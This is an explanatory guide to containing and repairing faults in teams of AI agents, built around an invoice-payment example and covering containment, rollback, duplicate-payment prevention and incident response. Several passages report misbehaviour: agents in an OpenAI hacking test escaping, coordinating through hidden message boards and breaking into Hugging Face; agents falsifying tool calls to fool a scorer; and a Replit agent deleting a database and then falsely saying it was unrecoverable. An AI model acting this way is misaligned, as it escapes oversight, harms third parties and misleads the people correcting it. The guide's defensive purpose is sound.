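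The two AIRLOCK methods differed less than you would expect from their medians. Over 36 matched runs, the cut kept only 2.9 percentage points more work than full quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance. The cut was clearly better in ten pairs of runs in which every tainted task also took undeclared actions and could start further tasks. In those runs, it kept all of the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%.

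A separate test of 54 runs suggests that most of the benefit comes from tracing what each agent read:

| Control | Clean runs, out of 54 | Work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the faulty agent's future connections | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Block every protected action | 54 | 65% |
| Stop all tasks that could come after the fault | 54 | 38% |
| Trace the taint and hold only tainted files and actions | 54 | 94% |
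| Full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Minimum cut | 54 | 100% |

The simple version in the fifth row doesn't pause agents or compute a minimum cut. It sent seven control messages per run, compared with 26.5 for the minimum cut. A company could start with this version and add the minimum cut only if faults in its system spread as densely as they did in those ten pairs of runs.

The agents in these workflows were ordinary programs. Zhan and colleagues also tested language models, in a smart home where agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar. They corrupted one booking, and the model that read it adopted the mistake in every run. Without containment, the agents then wrongly switched lamps and posted announcements. With either AIRLOCK method, no such actions occurred after the alarm. When the fault began with the main planner, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while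 the minimum cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

But an assistant that keeps running may keep saying false things. In another smart-home test with a late alarm, the cut protected the lamps, but the assistant still gave an average of 32.6 answers based on the bad schedule because the researchers had not listed answers as protected. Full quarantine allowed no such answers. The invoice company would have to decide whether to count the report writer's emails as protected, since they currently list six unpaid invoices as settled.

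### Where AIRLOCK falls short

AIRLOCK relies on the alarm to identify the correct starting point, but alarms often identify only a symptom. In 36 tests with such alarms, the system always ranked the symptom first and the true source second, so it began its trace from the symptom. In one type of workflow, the trace missed other branches fed by the same source, and none of the nine runs was clean. If the invoice company started its trace from one wrong payment, it would miss the other payments that used the record. The company should therefore hold everything that shares a plausible source with that payment until it knows more.

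The design also depends on agents not trying to evade it. An agent working against its instructions might look for a route that the supervising program doesn't monitor. The safety proof covers only actions that pass through AIRLOCK's gateway, so if the payment agent had its own copy of the bank password, the proof would not cover transfers it made directly.

The central coordinator became overloaded in larger tests. With 63 agents spread over 16, 32 or 63 sites, none of the 22 runs got far enough for AIRLOCK to declare the fault contained, and only one was clean. At 63 sites, the logs typically arrived between 52 and 91 seconds late. Even so, AIRLOCK never reported success and released no holds early. The invoice team is small enough to avoid this overload, but a company with dozens of agents would need to spread the coordinator's work over several machines.

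Zhan and colleagues designed the system, the workflows and most of the tests, and no outside group has repeated the results yet. But they wrote down their predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed, including that the cut would contain more faults than the simple tracing method. AIRLOCK doesn't repair what agents have already stored in memory, which takes a separate step.

### Trading halts as a test of automatic breakers

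AIRLOCK needs an alarm and a trace, whereas a circuit breaker can act on a single measurement. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the 1987 crash, and their experience shows how they can help or do harm.

In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index stops all trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, according to the New York Stock Exchange. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed these market-wide circuit breakers, concluded that they appeared to calm the market and did no harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall. Even with the halts, the index lost 7.6% on 9 March and 9.5% on 12 March, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going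 quiet last week* (2020).

China had a much worse experience with the circuit breaker it introduced at the start of 2016. According to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main share index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. On 7 January the market closed after 13 minutes of trading, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). The authorities suspended the breaker that evening.

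Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said the thresholds were too low and too close together. Once the first halt ended, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so investors had a reason to sell before it closed. Economists call this the magnet effect, and they disagree about whether it explains the Chinese falls. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders in the United States did the opposite in 2020 and held back just before the halts. The federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in defending their own rules.

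A warning can make software agents rush, as it can investors. When Biyani and colleagues told the model Kimi K3 to stop because it had nearly used up its token budget, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A company should therefore keep a breaker's thresholds out of its agents' instructions and have the harness trip the breaker without warning.

The size of the halt matters as well. A source at a European exchange told Fortune in 2020 that breakers on single stocks had worked well, while market-wide halts could add to uncertainty. Narrow breakers make sense for the invoice team too. The monitor described earlier raises about 23 alarms a day, most of them false, and a clerk needs ten minutes to check each one. If every alarm stopped the whole team during the check, the team would lose almost four hours of an eight-hour day. If each alarm stopped only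 one supplier's payments, it would delay at most one invoice from a supplier that sends five an hour.

The company could use two levels that are far apart. The first turns the group alarm for invoices that share a record into a breaker that stops payments to a supplier when the monitor flags three of its invoices within an hour. The second stops all payments if two suppliers trip the first level in the same hour.

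Suppose ten suppliers each send five invoices an hour, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of correct invoices at random. In a 2,000-hour working year, false alarms would trip the first level about 23 times, and they would trip the second about once in eight years. The second level would trip more often if the false alarms had a common cause. For example, if two banks merged and several suppliers changed their account numbers on the same day, the company might have to stop all payments while a clerk telephoned each supplier.

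## Restore a correct state and undo outside effects

At 11:00 the company put a hold on every payment that uses the 09:00 record. The hold prevents further losses, but the supplier records still contain the wrong number, and six payments have gone to the wrong account. The company should repair the damage in this order:

1. Establish what is true now.
2. Repair the state that the agents share.
3. Deal with the external effects.
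4. Restart the agents.
5. Check that the fault does not return.

If the company restarted the agents before repairing the records, they would read the wrong number again. If it paid the supplier before checking with the bank, it could pay twice. The only step worth taking early is to ask the bank to recall the six payments, because whoever owns the wrong account may move the money.

### Find out what is true

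The company should start from the bank statement, not from the agents' payment log. The statement shows that six transfers went to account B instead of the supplier's account A, and that none of the four queued transfers has been sent. If the bank had not answered one of the payment requests, the company would have to list that payment's status as unknown and take no action on it until the bank replied.

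The agents' own reports are poor evidence. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* counted 1,279 runs in which an agent carried out an action more than once. In 90% of them, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

Agents can also be wrong about whether a repair is possible. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database without his permission. The agent then told him that nobody could restore it, but Replit had checkpoints and recovered the data, as IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports. A spokesperson said the agent had made up its answer, and Replit changed it to search the company's documentation first. Someone who believed the agent might have given up, or overwritten the data while trying to rebuild it. A company whose agent deletes data should ask whoever runs the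 backups whether the data can be restored.

### Which remedy cures which fault

| Remedy | What it does | What it cures | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Repeats the failed step | Brief faults that struck before the action took effect, such as a dropped connection | A wrong record, which the agent reads again |
| Replan | Looks for another way to reach the goal | A step that has become impossible | A false belief that the new plan inherits |
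| Checkpoint and rollback | Restores a saved state | Wrong internal state, if the checkpoint is older than the fault | External effects |
| Durable execution | Logs each finished step and continues from there after a crash | Crashes and restarts | Wrong results, which the log preserves |
| Request keys | Let an outside service recognise a repeated request | Lost replies and repeated requests | A wrong payment sent once |
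| Compensation | Offsets an external effect with a new action | Effects that have a workable opposite | Effects that have none, such as a leaked secret |
| Removal of tainted memory | Deletes false entries and whatever agents derived from them | False facts that agents would reuse | Actions the agents have already taken |

The invoice team needs the last two remedies. Retrying would send more money to account B, because the payment agent detected no failure.

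Whether a retry is safe depends on when the fault occurred. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) interrupted business tasks, such as changing a database, at three points. It ran each task with and without the fault, and counted only cases where the agent succeeded without it. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered on four of the tasks.

| Method | Fault before the change began | Fault partway through | Change complete, reply lost |
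|---|---|---|---|
| Retry up to three times | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a request key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Keep a local journal of requests, then retry | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check whether the change happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

When the failure came before the change began, a plain retry worked as well as anything else. When it came partway through, checking before retrying rescued every run of one task, in which the agent could see that a new cloud service was already running, but no runs of the other three tasks. In one of those three, an interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked every later attempt, so the agent needed a way to clear the lock as well as see the problem.

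Keys seem to add little in the last column because few services in the test recognised them. When Sah and colleagues made the services in all 12 tasks recognise keys, recovery from a lost reply rose from 33% to 97% across those tasks. They added the check-first method after their main study, so the comparison with it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

Replanning goes wrong when an agent forgets what has already happened. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) gave four models a plan for getting guests to a wedding, then told them at 13:00 about an accident near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver from the wedding venue to the airport, although he had already left the airport with two guests. They would have arrived 55 minutes late for the photographs under this plan.

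SagaLLM, a layer of software that sits above the agents, keeps completed actions in a log that a planner can't rewrite, so a new plan covers only what remains. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also report that OpenAI's o1 found a workable plan. They compare individual plans on four problems and don't report success rates, so their results give some support for the design but little indication of how much it helps.

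### Remove the false record from memory

The company should correct the supplier record first, because other agents read from it. The next invoice from this supplier arrives at 11:12. If a clerk calls the supplier, confirms account A and corrects the record before then, the number of tainted invoices stays at ten.

The company should then follow the provenance record from the 09:00 entry and rebuild each tainted item from clean sources. The tainted items include the payment log and the cash forecast, which a search for account B would miss.

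Agents' conversations also need correcting. If the payment agent's conversation contains account B, telling the agent to ignore that number still leaves it in the model's input. It is safer to end the conversation and start a new one from the corrected record. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents often retried or replanned, but no response completely removed the wrong state.

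Restoring the whole shared memory to its 08:59 state would be simpler, but it would also erase two hours of correct updates. If the records agent had registered a new supplier at 10:15, for example, that supplier would disappear. Removing only the tainted entries keeps the rest, but requires a complete provenance record. If the record has gaps, the company can restore the older memory and re-enter the correct updates from their original documents.

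The company should mark the old entry as withdrawn and record the reason, instead of deleting it. Otherwise the records agent could find the supplier's letter again, see that the account is missing and put the wrong number back.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Suppose that at noon the company restores the whole team to a checkpoint saved just before the 09:00 entry. By noon, the payment agent has paid the other 90 invoices that arrived between 09:00 and 11:00. The restore erases those payments from the agents' memory and the payment log, but the money has left the bank and the invoices are still in the mailbox. The invoice reader reads them again, and the payment agent can pay them all a second time. At $1,000 an invoice, this repair would send out $90,000 by mistake, fifteen times the total of the six wrong payments.

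This can happen even if the bank checks for repeated requests, because a restored agent may reword a request, which the bank then treats as a new payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that small rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's text even at the setting that makes its output most predictable. In the AIRLOCK tests described earlier, LangGraph's rollback repeated 25 external actions.

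ACRFence is a proposed defence that sits between the agent and its tools. It logs every action that nobody can undo, and keeps this log outside the state that a rollback restores. When a restored agent makes a request, a small language model compares it with the log and looks for differences that matter, such as the amount or the recipient, ignoring those that don't, such as a timestamp. There are three possible outcomes:

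- If the request means the same as a logged one, the agent receives the stored reply and nothing happens outside.
- If the meaning has changed, ACRFence blocks the request and shows the earlier action. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of work.
- If the request relies on an approval that the agent has already used, ACRFence warns it before the call.

The last rule is necessary because restoring an agent may bring back a one-time approval it has already used, but no record that it used it. The service that accepts approvals should therefore keep its own list of used ones.

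Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence, and they note that the model comparing the requests could make mistakes. The invoice team can use an ordinary program instead of a model. Its payment requests contain the ledger's invoice number, so the program can look up whether the bank has already paid that invoice.

Durable execution also relies on a log. After a crash, the software reruns the workflow from the beginning but returns the stored result for each finished step. This works well for an ordinary program, which makes the same calls in the same order, but an agent may make different calls when it is rerun. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which defines how workflow software should save and resume its state, describes a system called Crab that returns stored responses for calls a restored agent had already completed.

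If the bank confirms a payment but the harness crashes before saving the confirmation, the log of finished steps shows the payment as unfinished, and the harness may send it again after restarting. The payment therefore also needs a unique key that lets the bank recognise a repeated request.

The company can avoid most of this by restoring only the supplier records. If it has to restore the whole team, a program should first use the bank statement to mark every paid invoice. Keys made from the ledger's invoice numbers add further protection, but only while the bank stores them. If the bank deletes keys after 24 hours, they won't help a company that restores Friday's checkpoint on Monday.

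### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Checking the bank statement before resending a payment can still lead to a double payment, because the original request may still be on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose a payment request times out and the statement shows nothing. The request may be lost for good, or it may arrive in ten minutes, and both cases look the same until then. An agent that resends after five minutes when the request is lost will also resend when it is only late, and the supplier will then be paid twice.

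In that study, frontier models rarely duplicated an action when the reply was lost but the action was already visible (0.5% of runs). They did much worse when the action came late. The researchers then tested software that waits before it checks and resends, using late requests that took between 40 seconds and two hours to arrive.

| Method | Runs with no duplicate and a completed task | Average time per run |
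|---|---|---|
| Check immediately, then resend | 36% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, check, then resend | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, check, then resend | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every service accepts keys, and the harness attaches them | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting works if the longest possible delay is short and known. When every late request arrived after exactly 90 seconds, waiting two minutes succeeded in 99% of runs. The company should therefore ask its bank how long a request can stay in transit, and whether it can look up the status of a request that has not yet appeared on the statement.

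None of the 432 resent requests that carried the original key caused a duplicate. Duplicates occurred only when the first attempt had no key or, in two cases, when the agent changed the key for the second attempt. The harness should create the key before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry.

Some precautions made matters worse. When the harness resent failed requests without telling the model, the share of runs that ended correctly fell from 72% to 50%. Being able to check could also mislead agents. Frontier models duplicated 28–31% of the actions they could look up, but only 13% of those they couldn't, because they usually asked a person about those. All these services were simulated, so the percentages may differ for a real bank, but the proof applies to any service without keys.

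### Offset what nobody can erase

The six payments have already gone through, so the company has to compensate for them. The standard method comes from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described how to split a long job into small steps and give each one an action that offsets it. They called such a job a saga. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the steps and C₁, C₂ and so on are their compensations, then a failure at step j triggers

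C_{j−1}, C_{j−2}, …, C₁.

For a trip, T₁ could book the flight, T₂ the hotel and T₃ the train. If the train booking fails, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backward because later steps may depend on earlier ones. SagaLLM also records these dependencies, so it can cancel only the bookings that a failure affects.

Compensation rarely undoes all the effects of an action. The airline may charge for the cancellation, and a customer who gets a refund for a double charge has still been without the money for a while. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* therefore counts a duplicate charge as a failure even when the agent later refunds it.

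Developers have to prepare a way to undo an action's effects before the agent takes it. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for running agents' actions, proposes keeping a copy of an email before an agent deletes it, since the agent may not be able to get it back from the mail service. It also suggests grouping actions and saving the state at certain points, because making every action reversible takes a lot of storage. If an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the possible damage beforehand, for example by letting an agent read emails but not send them.

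In similar advice to IT Brew, PwC's Avinash Rajeev recommends using a fixed script for critical changes and having it write an "undo file" with either the original state or the exact steps to restore it. This would make the records agent's update easy to reverse, but not a bank transfer, because somebody else then controls the money.

For the invoice team, the repair looks like this:

| Item | Repair | Check |
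|---|---|---|
| Six payments to account B | Ask the bank to recall them, and pay the supplier's account A | The statement shows one transfer to A for each invoice |
| Four queued payments | Cancel them and create new ones from the invoices and the corrected record | None of the new requests leads to B |
| Payment log | Reopen the six debts, and list the recalls separately | The log agrees with the statement |
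| Cash forecast | Calculate it again from the corrected log | It includes the six debts |
| 10:00 report | Send the accounts department a correction | The department confirms that it has the correction |

The company can pay the supplier before the recalls finish, because it owes that money whether or not the bank gets the $6,000 back. But the keys that prevent duplicate payments can now block the correct ones. If the key comes from the invoice number alone, the bank already has it on file for the transfer to account B, so it may return the old result or reject the request because the account is different. The repair program therefore needs a new key for each of the six payments, such as the invoice number followed by "correction 1". Only the repair program should be able to create such keys, since an agent that could create them might accidentally bypass the protection against duplicates.

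The four queued invoices can keep their original keys if the bank has never received a request for them. If the company had already sent the bank scheduled payment instructions for them, it would have to cancel the instructions and wait for confirmation.

Recalling a duplicate transfer can cause another duplicate. When the bank returns the money, the payment agent may treat the return as a failed payment and pay the supplier again, although the supplier already has its money. The log should therefore link every returned transfer to its recall.

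The forecast comes next. Suppose the company has $100,000 in the bank at 11:00, after the six wrong payments, and each of the ten invoices is for $1,000.

| | Forecast from the wrong log | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the bank | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Debts that the log lists as open, including the four queued invoices | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Debts that the log wrongly lists as settled | $0 | $6,000 |
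| Spare cash | $40,000 | $34,000 |

The company should add recalled money to the forecast only when it arrives. If three of the six transfers come back, spare cash rises to $37,000. Counting all six recalls in advance would return the forecast to the wrong figure of $40,000. Once the forecast is right, the planner can reschedule the unpaid invoices. Payments made slightly early to genuine suppliers don't need compensation.

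### How often agents recover unaided

Agents sometimes repair their own mistakes before anyone steps in. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues measured how often this happens after a hardware memory fault (*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, 2026). They changed two bits in one randomly chosen model weight, one of the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and then let the agent use the damaged model for the rest of the run.

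In a test with several rounds of tool use, many damaged models wrote malformed tool calls, which the tools could not carry out. The agents still completed the task in 24.4% of these runs with Qwen3.6-27B, 25.9% with Qwen3.8-27B and 3.3% with Granite 4.1-30B. Some agents noticed that the change they wanted had not happened. Others compared their call with the tool's description and corrected it.

These rates are low partly because the tasks were hard. In one comparison, an undamaged Qwen3.6-27B completed only 56% of them, so the malformed calls don't account for all the failures.

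No agent recovered from a runaway output, in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its limit, because the test ended the run when such an output contained no valid action. A harness could instead cut off the output and load a fresh copy of the model before trying again, since a plain retry would use the same damaged weights. Cutting off the output early would also save money, because runs with runaway outputs accounted for 96% of the extra tokens that the faults caused.

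Malformed calls are easier to recover from than most faults because the tool doesn't carry them out. Rubey and colleagues also found damaged models that wrote fluent, valid requests with the wrong content, such as a wrong number. The invoice team had this kind of fault.

### Restart without making matters worse

A repair can go wrong, so the company needs a way to undo it. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a team of agents that finds and repairs faults in cloud services. Its main safety rule is that a failed repair must not leave the service worse than before. If a repair doesn't work, the system undoes it and tries another. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier repair agents, and the researchers attribute much of the improvement to undoing and retrying.

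The rule suits changes to a cloud service's settings, which software can usually reverse, but it can't make a second wrong payment harmless. Evidence from everyday use is also scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on the reliability of such systems, found only one study of agent applications in production that supported practices of this kind. Most of the other evidence came from software repositories and test systems.

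Undoing a change can also cause more damage than the original fault, as happened at the American trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to install new trading software on one of Knight's eight servers. The new software reused a marker that had once switched on an old trading function. When marked orders reached that server, they started the old function, which kept sending orders to the market even after it had filled the customer's order.

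Staff tried to fix this by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Marked orders kept arriving and now triggered the old function on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million.

The older software had been safe only while no incoming order carried the marker. A team of agents can have the same problem. If the company changed the format of payment requests last week and then restored an older version of the payment program, that version might misread an amount in the new format. Before restoring anything, the company should stop new work from reaching the agents, then test the older version on today's messages while it is disconnected from the bank.

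A repair may also work at first and then fail. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested agents on 20 realistic tasks of keeping computer services running. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 65% of the time. Common causes of failure were repairs that didn't last and agents that declared success too early.

Correcting the invoice team's record doesn't remove the cause of the wrong account number. To find the cause, the company can give the records agent the same letter several times in a copy of the system that cannot change the real records. If the letter contains account A and the agent sometimes writes B, the agent will probably misread other letters too. If the letter contains B, it is a forgery, and the company should keep it as evidence but remove it from the mailbox that the agents read. In either case, a clerk needs to confirm the next change of account.

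The invoice that arrives at 11:12 is the first chance to test the whole repair. The company can let it go through every step except the transfer and check that the payment request would send the money to account A. It can then release that payment, wait for it to appear on the bank statement, and release the other payments. For the rest of the day, a program should compare every payment to this supplier with the confirmed account and the list of invoices already paid, to catch renewed use of account B or a second payment for any of the ten invoices.

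## Run the human response, from first alarm to restart

When the supplier called at 11:00, people had to decide whether to hold the payments, ask the bank to recall the money and, later, release the first correct payment. They can act quickly only if the company has settled beforehand who decides what. For the invoice team, the list could be short:

| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anyone who receives an alarm can hold one supplier's payments; the finance manager can stop all payments | At once |
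| Keep the evidence | A technician | Before anyone corrects the record |
| Tell others | The finance manager | At once, starting with the bank |
| Investigate | Someone who did not set up the agents | Once the payments are on hold |
| Approve the restart | The finance director | After seeing the investigator's evidence |

Each person needs a deputy, because an alarm can come at night or during a holiday.

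OpenAI and Hugging Face had to carry out all of these duties in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response do not learn what the board means |
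| 27 June | A security tool detects unusual network activity | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the collapse of the package service that carries the board | Responders take the service offline and rebuild it, which clears the board |
| 7–8 July | The hacking tests resume, and agents set up a new board | OpenAI does not notice the new board |
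| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and removes the attackers' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, and tells the public a day later |

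### Decide who may stop the system

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were exchanging messages through the package service but let the test continue. Suspicious activity is easy to dismiss during a hacking test because the agents are supposed to be hacking.

OpenAI has since made pausing the default. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), responders should now pause the activity behind an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The company aims to page them within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. It is also developing software that ends a test if nobody answers the page.

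On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, at 14:43 according to OpenAI's timeline, and created a new administrator account. If OpenAI had rated the alert as most severe and met both of its new time limits, the tests would have stopped by 13:03, before the agents read the secrets.

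The invoice company can work out whether it should also pause first. About 15% of its monitor's alarms are real. Suppose a clerk needs half an hour to judge one. If payments to the supplier continue during that time, two or three go to the wrong account when the alarm is real. If the company holds them, the same number are late when the alarm is false. Holding is better if

0.15 × L > 0.85 × h,

where L is the cost of one misdirected payment and h the cost of one late payment. L therefore has to be more than about 5.7 times h. Recovering a misdirected payment takes an hour of staff time, so the company should hold the payments unless half an hour's delay costs it more than about ten minutes of work per invoice. It rarely will.

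A mistaken hold on one supplier does little harm, so every clerk should be able to impose one without asking. Fewer people should be able to lift a hold, because doing so can cause more damage.

The company also needs someone on call whenever the agents are running. All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends (Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July), and the agents also moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

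### Save the evidence before the repair

On 5 July, OpenAI's responders correctly saved the package service's storage before rebuilding the service. But the people in charge didn't understand what the agents had been using it for, so they treated the incident as a security flaw in one program and fixed that flaw. OpenAI acknowledges that its leaders didn't understand the significance of the messages at the time. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had a new board on the rebuilt service.

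Saving evidence therefore helps only if someone reads it and compares it with earlier warnings. With a shared list of incidents, the people who handled the 5 July outage could have known about the sightings from late May and 27 June.

The invoice company could lose much of its evidence during an ordinary repair:

| Evidence | How a repair could destroy it |
|---|---|
| The 09:00 supplier record and its history | Someone types the right number over the wrong one |
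| The supplier's letter and the email that carried it | Someone deletes the letter so that the agents cannot read it again |
| The agents' conversations | Someone restarts the agents |
| The versions of the models, instructions and permissions | An automatic update replaces them |
| The payment queue at 11:00 | Someone cancels the queued payments |

The technician should copy these items somewhere the agents can't reach and note the time of each copy. The transcripts from the OpenAI tests recorded roughly when each agent started and finished, but not when it took each action, so outside investigators had to reconstruct those times. Many of the transcripts also lacked small parts, often because the agents' working environments had reset.

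Agents can also falsify evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found clear signs of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one test, an agent appeared to run one command while the system ran another. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not human investigators, and all the falsification the researchers saw was small. But such a transcript could mislead an investigator who doesn't compare it with records outside the agent's control, such as the invoice team's bank statement.

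Responders also need a communication channel that the agents can't read. During the incident, agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and for sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If the invoice team's report-writing agent can read the company's email, staff should discuss the incident by telephone.

Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first refused. Their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator who submitted attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and ran it on its own computers, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. The work took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days. It advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

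Courts and regulators may want the evidence too, so a company should suspend any automatic deletion of logs and messages as soon as it opens an incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that by the time OpenAI's technical report appeared, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents.

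### Tell the people who can limit the harm

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was behind it. It told users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, reported the incident to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists. It also said it didn't yet know which model had driven the agents or whether the attack had affected customers' data.

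Each company had part of the evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Once the companies compared evidence, they could connect their cases within a day. They had not made the connection on the 17 July call because OpenAI was asking only about its own data.

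Other companies besides Hugging Face needed to know. Agents had taken over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and had stored files in somebody's account at another service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI also reported the flaws in the package service to its developer, JFrog, so that JFrog could fix them for other customers.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection. In a case involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the delay was much longer: the government received a report in September about access that took place in June. Until a system's owner knows about such access, it has no particular reason to replace credentials, save logs or warn the people whose records are in the system.

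OpenAI took longer to give the public a full account than to give it the basic facts. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had given no date. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23 pages with what OpenAI had released. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including details the rest of the industry could study, and for $100 million worth of computing resources to build defences. OpenAI's full report came 37 days after it made the connection.

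Some of that delay is understandable, because OpenAI was still finding new facts in late July, and a detailed report can help other attackers if it appears before developers have fixed the flaws. But the people at risk need to know only what the agents reached, when, and what to do about it. The invoice company should call the bank within minutes, then the supplier, and send the accounts department a correction the same day. If the supplier's letter was forged, the company should also tell the police and warn the supplier that someone is using its name.

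### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to public authorities. These duties apply mainly to companies that develop AI, not to those that use it. The table shows the rules as of October 2026.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Not in practice, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later |
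| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Incidents much like those in SB 53 | 72 hours | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

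SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four things:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
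- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

There are no reports that the attack on Hugging Face injured anyone, so only the last item could plausibly apply. The agents did falsify some records of their actions, but they did so to fool a scorer. They were also being tested, although for hacking rather than deception. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the incident counts. If it does, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's deadline was 4 August. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have ended on 23 July.

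Another reason the EU's position is unclear is that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took a smaller part, is a commercial product, but it ran without its usual safeguards in the test.

None of the three laws clearly covers a near miss. The message board in late May had injured nobody and damaged nothing outside OpenAI, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it, although it was the earliest useful warning. The invoice company's six wrong payments also fall outside all three laws, because the company didn't develop the model and paying invoices isn't a use the EU lists as high-risk. The company may still have to notify someone under its contracts, its insurance policy or data protection law.

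The EU's rules for high-risk systems also protect evidence. A provider must investigate a serious incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A company that rebuilt a faulty service before reporting the incident could break this rule.

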